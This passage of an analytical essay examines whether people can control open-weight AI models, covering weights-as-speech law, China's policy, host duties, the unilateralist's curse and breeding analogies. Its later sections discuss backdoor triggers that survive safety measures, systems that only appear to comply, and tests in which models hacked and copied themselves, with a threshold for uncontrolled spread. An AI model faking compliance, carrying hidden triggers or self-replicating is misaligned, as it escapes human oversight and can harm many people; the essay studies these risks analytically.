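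That principle suits BSA's members, who sell software under their own names. It is harder to apply to the modifier in country A, who doesn't deploy anything. The modifier's only relevant conduct is the release, which is the act BSA wants lawmakers to disregard.

### Are weights speech?

An American law that required a licence to publish weights would probably be challenged under the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish. In the closest case, Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm, but the State Department used export rules to refuse permission for both the source code and a paper about it. A district court held that both were speech, according to an article in Lawfare. The government later relaxed its rules, and the appeals ended without a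 lasting precedent.

The same article argues against protection for weights, because the court had stressed that people can read source code, and nobody can read billions of numbers in that way. Another Lawfare article argues instead that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", because they are made from expression and model it. If so, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling purpose and was narrowly designed to achieve it. A ban on models that demonstrably help people make biological weapons might pass that test, but a ban on all Chinese models would have more difficulty.

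In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. In other areas, such protections include precise criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. They would make it harder for officials to abuse licensing, and a system that had them from the start might survive a later ruling that weights are speech.

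Whether a model counts as speech matters most for people who publish, host or modify it. Someone who uses a model to write ransomware can't defend themselves by claiming the model was speech.

### China's undecided position

Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models, so a decision in Beijing could affect the supply more than one in Washington. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage "open source and openness", but he also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable and for better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against taking the call for openness as a promise that the releases will continue, as some observers did. According to Webster, the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

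Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. The Chinese government apparently considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open releases have brought China influence, goodwill and potential cloud customers, and they put pressure on American companies' prices. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the strategy as giving away the weights, selling the technology around them, and profiting from the resulting dependence.

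Webster thinks the Chinese government is unlikely to crack down on open models for helping dissidents, because it already monitors Chinese internet users closely and the most capable models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Some people do expect such a crackdown, but a model that could help people attack Chinese computer systems seems a more plausible trigger. Beijing's draft export controls might be an early sign of a change, but they could also remain unused.

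### Which duties would have stopped the ransomware?

Most of these rules would have made no difference in the invented case. The EU's rules don't treat the modifier as a provider. An export control would have come too late, since the weights were already public. A ban on business use wouldn't have applied to the user. Ransomware is already a crime in most countries, so police in country C could arrest the user if they found that person, but that would be too late to help the clinic.

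A stricter rule for modifiers wouldn't have helped much by itself. Suppose country A fined anyone who published a model with its refusals removed. A modifier who used a pseudonym would still be hard to find. The fine would matter more if country B required its hosts to verify uploaders' identities and share them with foreign investigators. Some modifiers would then stop, and others would move to a host in a country without such a rule. Hobbyists with harmless models would also lose their anonymity.

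A legal duty on the host could by itself have changed the outcome if it had applied early enough. If country B had required hosts to remove such models within days of a credible report, a casual user who arrived later might have given up, though a committed criminal probably wouldn't have. Without that rule, country C could only have blocked the address, and a moderately skilled user can get around a block.

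If the model had been too large for the user's own computer, the user would have had to rent a server, and a cloud company with a duty to check its customers could have refused the job or kept records for the police. If the modifier had built a paid service for making fake nudes and offered it in the EU, the nudification ban would have applied, and authorities might have cut off the service's payments without learning the owner's name.

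Stopping the original developer from publishing the weights would have been the surest way to prevent this particular attack, because there would have been nothing to modify. But a test before release probably wouldn't have stopped publication. To refuse release, a regulator would have had to conclude that a stripped 31-billion-weight model added substantially to what criminals could already do, and a mistaken refusal would have denied the model to everyone who wanted it for something else. Such a test makes more sense for models that could help cause a catastrophe than for ones that make ordinary crimes somewhat easier.

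The duty would also have to apply wherever developers can build such a model, since a single country without it could supply the file. MacCarthy and Amodei both conclude that China would have to take part, and both think it might agree to narrow measures against dangers it shares. Nearly all the developers on Lambert and Brand's list are based in China or the United States, so an agreement between the two countries would cover them.

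## Do many uncoordinated choices add up to control?

An agreement between China and the United States could cover nearly every future base model, but millions of people would still have copies of models already published. Most of these people don't know one another and will never agree on what to do with them. Whether humans control what happens to these models depends on what "control" means, and the two sides of the debate often use the word differently.

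### Choice, steering and prevention

In its weakest sense, control means that each copy exists because someone decided to make it. Almost every copy of an open-weight model meets this definition. Even a script that converts a hundred models overnight runs because its owner started it, though the owner may never look at the results.

Control can also mean steering, in which people's choices together shape which variants are common. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the evolutionary forces that determine whether an organism survives, because these choices influence which models people use, ban or copy. This influence amounts to steering only if the outcome also resembles something people wanted.

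The most demanding sense of control is prevention, where someone can stop a given variant from existing. A company can do this with its own closed model by never making the variant or by deleting it.

Suppose one person makes a model that is good at emptying bank accounts. Fifty people use it, and five million use something harmless. A person chose to make each copy, and the harmful model has only about 0.001% of users, so people's choices are steering the spread of copies well. But those choices haven't prevented the harmful model from being used, and its fifty users may still rob thousands of people.

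Companies that host models have similarly limited influence. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025, when thousands were available for download. Commercial hosts evidently make uncensored models less common than they might otherwise be, but they can't stop anyone from making one.

Boudry's examples of medieval farmers and dog breeders show that domestication can work through choice alone, which is some evidence that uncoordinated choices can steer which copies spread. But none of these people could have prevented a stranger from breeding a vicious dog. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want that kind of prevention, which is why it worries them so much that anyone can copy and alter published weights. Both sides can be right, because people can still choose which open models to use, even though it is nearly impossible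 to prevent others from copying and altering them.

Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks more directly about steering. Their demand for principles of planning requires at least steering, but Hendrycks doubts that people can keep steering under competition, since they can make every choice of AI system themselves and still feel forced to choose the most competitive one.

How much prevention matters depends on what a model can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that publishing the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. If a model had an expert's knowledge of viruses, one malicious amateur with a copy might be able to cause a catastrophe, even if everyone else behaved well.

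### Changing a population without meaning to

People can change a population a great deal without directing the change. Charles Darwin called this unconscious selection in *The Origin of Species*. People who keep pointers try to get good dogs and breed from the best of them. They don't intend to alter the breed, but over centuries their choices alter it. Darwin also describes two flocks of Leicester sheep that their owners, Buckley and Burgess, had bred from the same original stock for more than fifty years. Neither man wanted a new variety, and nobody suspected either of crossbreeding his flock with other sheep, but the flocks came to look like different breeds.

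According to Darwin, whoever first picked out a pigeon with a slightly larger tail "never dreamed" what its descendants would become. Similarly, most people who download a model for its prose or its lack of refusals aren't trying to influence what others can get. But a redistributor who takes requests, or an uploader who watches the download counter, may respond to those choices. In the Price equation, the resulting change would count as selection or modification whether or not anyone had intended it.

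Selection can also change the standards people use to select. Darwin noticed that once pigeon breeds were well established, fanciers rejected as faults the kind of small differences people had earlier valued. A language model has more opportunity than a pigeon to change what people want, because it may talk to its user every day. Someone used to a flattering model may find an honest one cold, and then freely choose another flattering one.

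Even a weak effect of this kind could add up. In a hypothetical population, 20% of users prefer a flattering model at first. Each year a tenth of the others try one, and half of those come to prefer it permanently. After ten years, about 52% of users prefer flattery. All of them made a choice, and a survey would show that the popular models match people's tastes, even though the models had produced many of those tastes.

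Boudry's view that people's tastes are enough to explain what they breed is convincing when those tastes are fixed. But if using a model changes people's tastes, we also have to explain why they like flattery more than they used to. Researchers could study this by randomly assigning people a flattering or a plain model for several months and then letting them choose between the two.

### The chance of one exception

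Prevention can fail because of a single person. Let N be the number of holders, and let p be the chance that any one of them spreads a particular harmful variant. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of 2,000 holders, the low estimate for the number of redistributors, has a probability p = 0.001 of spreading the variant, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. With a million holders and p = 0.000001, it is about 63%. Each holder in the second case is a thousand times less likely to spread the variant, but the chance falls by only about a quarter because there are 500 times as many holders.

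For small p, the chance that at least one holder spreads the variant depends almost entirely on N × p, the average number of holders who spread it. This average is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. A law that stopped half of the 2,000 holders from sharing models would reduce the chance only from 86% to 63%. If there were still 2,000 holders, each would have to be about 200 times less likely to spread the variant for the chance to fall to 1%. If the chance is 63% every year, the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 95%.

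These results concern whether a variant exists, not how common it is. On average, only two of the 2,000 holders, or one of the million, spread it. It becomes common only if many other people copy it, and if they dislike it, it may never have more than a few users. Keeping it that rare would be enough control for a chatbot that insults people, but not for a model that can help start an epidemic.

### The unilateralist's curse

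Making holders more responsible would not be enough to solve this problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why with a case in which several people could each take some action alone, such as publishing a discovery. Each person wants to act only if the action benefits everyone, but each person's estimate of the benefit contains a random error. The action happens if even one estimate is positive.

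Suppose an action's true value is −1, so it would be harmful, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of judging the action beneficial. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. The person who acts tends to be the one who overestimates the value most. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin released European rabbits in Australia, thinking that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't, and his release was enough to cause an ecological disaster.

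A thousand people may be able to make a particular derivative of a model and rightly decide that it is too dangerous to release. Their decisions make no difference if one other person thinks it is harmless and uploads it.

Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, a group's average judgement tends to approach the truth as the group grows, if each member is right more often than not and their errors are uncorrelated. But the highest estimate in the group tends to get further from the truth. This contrast helps explain the dispute about open weights. Average tastes strongly influence which variants become common, so having more holders can improve how that spread is steered. It also makes it harder to prevent a variant from existing at all, because that depends on the most extreme judgement among the holders.

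A group can avoid the unilateralist's curse by sharing information, voting or deferring to an institution. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. Anonymous uploaders would find it much harder to coordinate, though the few redistributors who make most of the conversions could try. People who can't communicate can still become more cautious. In one version of the model, when there are two potential actors, each should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1. But none of these methods helps with someone who has a copy of the model weights and wants to do harm.

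Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often contain the curse even if individuals ignore it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and expected future AI to involve all three. Most derivatives don't need that much caution. For example, people can ignore a model that writes bad poetry.

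### When holders don't decide independently

The formula assumes that holders decide independently, but many use the same tools and read the same guides. In an extreme case, the 2,000 holders fall into 20 groups of 100, and everyone in a group makes the same decision. The chance that at least one group spreads the harmful variant is then only about 2%, because there are only 20 separate decisions. But if a group does spread it, 100 holders do so, and the average number of holders who spread it is still two. Shared habits can therefore make a harmful variant less likely to spread at all, but more widespread if it does.

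A new tool can also increase p, the chance that any one holder spreads the variant, for everyone. If p is normally 0.0001, the chance that at least one of 2,000 holders spreads the variant is 18%. A program that made p ten times as high would increase that chance to 86%. Weidmann's program for uncensoring models probably had this kind of effect, although the number of new uncensored originals rose less than fourfold.

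Holders also differ from one another. If two of the 2,000 are determined to spread the variant and the other 1,998 never would, the average p is still 0.001, but the variant is certain to spread. Better education for typical holders would not stop these two. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding why the number of holders matters than for predicting a particular disaster, especially since nobody knows p for any real variant.

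### What a breeder needs

To control a trait, a breeder has to meet three requirements:

- They can see the trait.
- They can decide which individuals reproduce.
- They can remove unwanted stock.

Darwin thought that people could hardly select a trait unless it was externally visible. Users easily notice when a model refuses a request, but they often can't tell which of two models is more capable, and some traits are much harder to detect. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry mention triggers that survive ordinary safety measures. A trigger is an input that makes a model depart from its usual behavior, and one known only to its author may never come up in normal use.

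Having many users helps expose faults that occur at random. If a million users each send a model 1,000 requests, a fault that occurs once in a million requests will appear about 1,000 times. A laboratory is unlikely to test a model that thoroughly. But users must recognize the fault, report it, and know which version they were running, which is difficult when so many derivatives are poorly documented.

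Even a breeder who can see the desired trait may get others along with it. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. According to *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, since rewarding a model for one behaviour can make others more common too. Some side effects, such as a small change in honesty, would be much harder to notice than floppy ears.

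Checking a model also takes effort, and people have an incentive to leave it to others. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) imagine AI systems that sometimes fail and need people to restore them. Some help people even though this reduces their own reproduction, and they can survive competition with selfish systems only if people are good enough at restoring the helpful ones. If failures occur in 2% of generations and helping reduces reproduction by 10%, people have to direct more than 85.5% of their restoration to the helpful ones, even if the systems can't restore themselves.

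If careful people get this right 95% of the time and everyone else chooses at random, about 79% of people have to be careful. But when everyone shares the benefits equally, careful people do worse than careless ones because only they do the work of checking, so in the model they gradually disappear. Someone who spends a weekend testing a derivative mostly helps strangers, who can download it without testing anything. The incentive to let others do the checking applies to files on Hugging Face, but the exact thresholds don't, because people copy those files for many reasons.

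The second requirement is control over reproduction, which holders have over their own copies but almost never over anyone else's. Darwin thought there were few distinct cat breeds because cats wander at night, which kept owners from choosing the cats' mates. Pigeons pair for life, so fanciers could keep several breeds in one aviary without mixing them. Published models are more like cats, since anyone can merge two of them. A dog breeder can also neuter a puppy before selling it, but a developer that publishes weights gives everyone what they need to make more copies.

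The number of animals matters too. Darwin quotes a remark that sheep in parts of Yorkshire could never be improved because they belonged to poor people and were "mostly in small lots". Nurserymen had more to choose from because they raised large stocks of plants. Large redistributors of models have an even bigger selection, but Darwin thought a breeder also had to pay very close attention to each individual, which an account that converts thousands of models can't do.

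Holders do worst on the third requirement, removing unwanted variants. Seed-raisers go over their beds and pull up "rogues", the plants that deviate from the standard. But the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that nobody can remove every copy of a published model.

The formula for exceptions shows why removal is so hard. The deepfake models on Civitai and similar sites averaged about 430 downloads each. If each download had a 1% chance of leading someone to keep the file and share it again, the chance of this happening at least once was about 99%. Eradication is also rare in biology. Boudry gives the example of smallpox, still the only human disease that people have eradicated, after centuries of effort.

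Boudry also says that AI companies respond to apparent deception by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. This is a good example of breeding. A company with a closed model can complete the process by retiring the old version, which a developer of open weights can't do.

### Why having many holders might be safer

Central control solves the problem of exceptions by giving one party the decision, but that party can also be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest person able to take an action decides for everyone. This rule would lift the unilateralist's curse, because only one person's judgement would count, but it would not protect anyone from that person's errors. Similarly, if a company controls the only copy of a model and trains it badly, every user gets the same flaw.

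Independent holders can correct such a mistake. If one reviewer is right 80% of the time, a majority of five independent reviewers is right 94% of the time. People who have the weights can also fix the model and publish the corrected version without the developer's permission. The industry letter published by Microsoft argues that many teams can find and repair weaknesses in open models.

Having many holders could also help with defence. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines what happens if a developer withholds a model but people can eventually get a comparable one elsewhere. The chance that a group has a substitute after t years is

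1 − e^(−λt),

where λ is the rate at which the group finds one. Commey's baseline values are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, who have fewer ways to get around restrictions. After a year, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute but only 50% of the defenders. Releasing the model at the start would have given access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders.

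Defenders also benefit from being different. In Commey's model, additional maintainers protect software, languages and countries that more copies of the same defence wouldn't reach. Central access has its own risks, such as an attack on the provider, political capture, or a failure that affects all users at once.

Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions, so open release isn't always better. Amateur attackers gain the most from release because they may have no other way to get a comparable model, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The model's baseline rates are also assumptions, and a different estimate of how quickly attackers find substitutes could change the ranking.

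In Lo and Zhao's model, strict penalties combined with imperfect tests can favour AI systems that only appear to comply. Good behaviour produced by restrictions can also disappear after the restrictions end. A developer ends most of its own restrictions when it publishes a model's weights, so good behaviour before release may be a poor guide to which variants will do well later.

The same formula applies to helpful exceptions as to harmful ones. If each of 2,000 holders has a one-in-1,000 chance of discovering an important safeguard, there is an 86% chance that at least one will. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people who defied the majority have done far more good than harm, citing Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. Bostrom and colleagues admit that more conformity might not have improved history, but suspect that people remember successful defiance better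 than failures.

Having many holders is a good safeguard against mistakes that people can notice and repair, but a weak one against rare disasters that they can't reverse. If one holder uses a model to write malware, another may use it to write a patch that protects everyone who installs it. But no later use of the model could bring back people who had died in an engineered epidemic. Even the essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution.

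### If models copy themselves

So far, both the risks and the benefits of having many holders have depended on people copying the models. In tests, some open-weight models have copied themselves to other computers without human help (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). If this became the main way models spread, Boudry's argument would no longer hold, because a model could reproduce whether or not anyone liked it.

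A model that occasionally copied itself wouldn't be enough to cause this. Let R be the average number of further copies that each copy makes without a person's decision. If R is less than 1, each copy that a person makes eventually leads to an average total of

1/(1 − R)

copies, including the first. This is two copies if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. The population would still depend on human decisions, though each would have larger consequences. If R stayed above 1, the population could keep growing without any further decisions until it ran out of computers or people stopped it.

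Rana and Singh want measurable thresholds for the change from breeding to an open ecosystem, and R = 1 would be a natural choice. A successful self-copying test shows that a model can do this, but not that R would be above 1 on the open internet.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that copies its weights exactly can replicate but can't evolve, because natural selection needs heritable differences. In experiments with very small language models, some changes passed from parent to offspring, and selection improved the models. But selection also tends to reduce mutation rates, and a language model, unlike an organism, could reduce its own mutation rate to zero. Hintze thinks that if today's large models spread secretly, they would be easy to detect because they need so much computing power, though better hardware and algorithms may change this.

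Humans could therefore lose control over copying before models begin to evolve on their own. A million identical copies could still do a lot of damage, and people might supply the variation that evolution requires by releasing several versions.

The models would at least start with traits that people gave them. A commenter on Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs aren't wolves and keep many of the traits humans bred into their ancestors. An escaped model might similarly remain fairly docile. But this depends on which model escapes, and a holder who lets one loose on purpose probably wouldn't choose the most docile.
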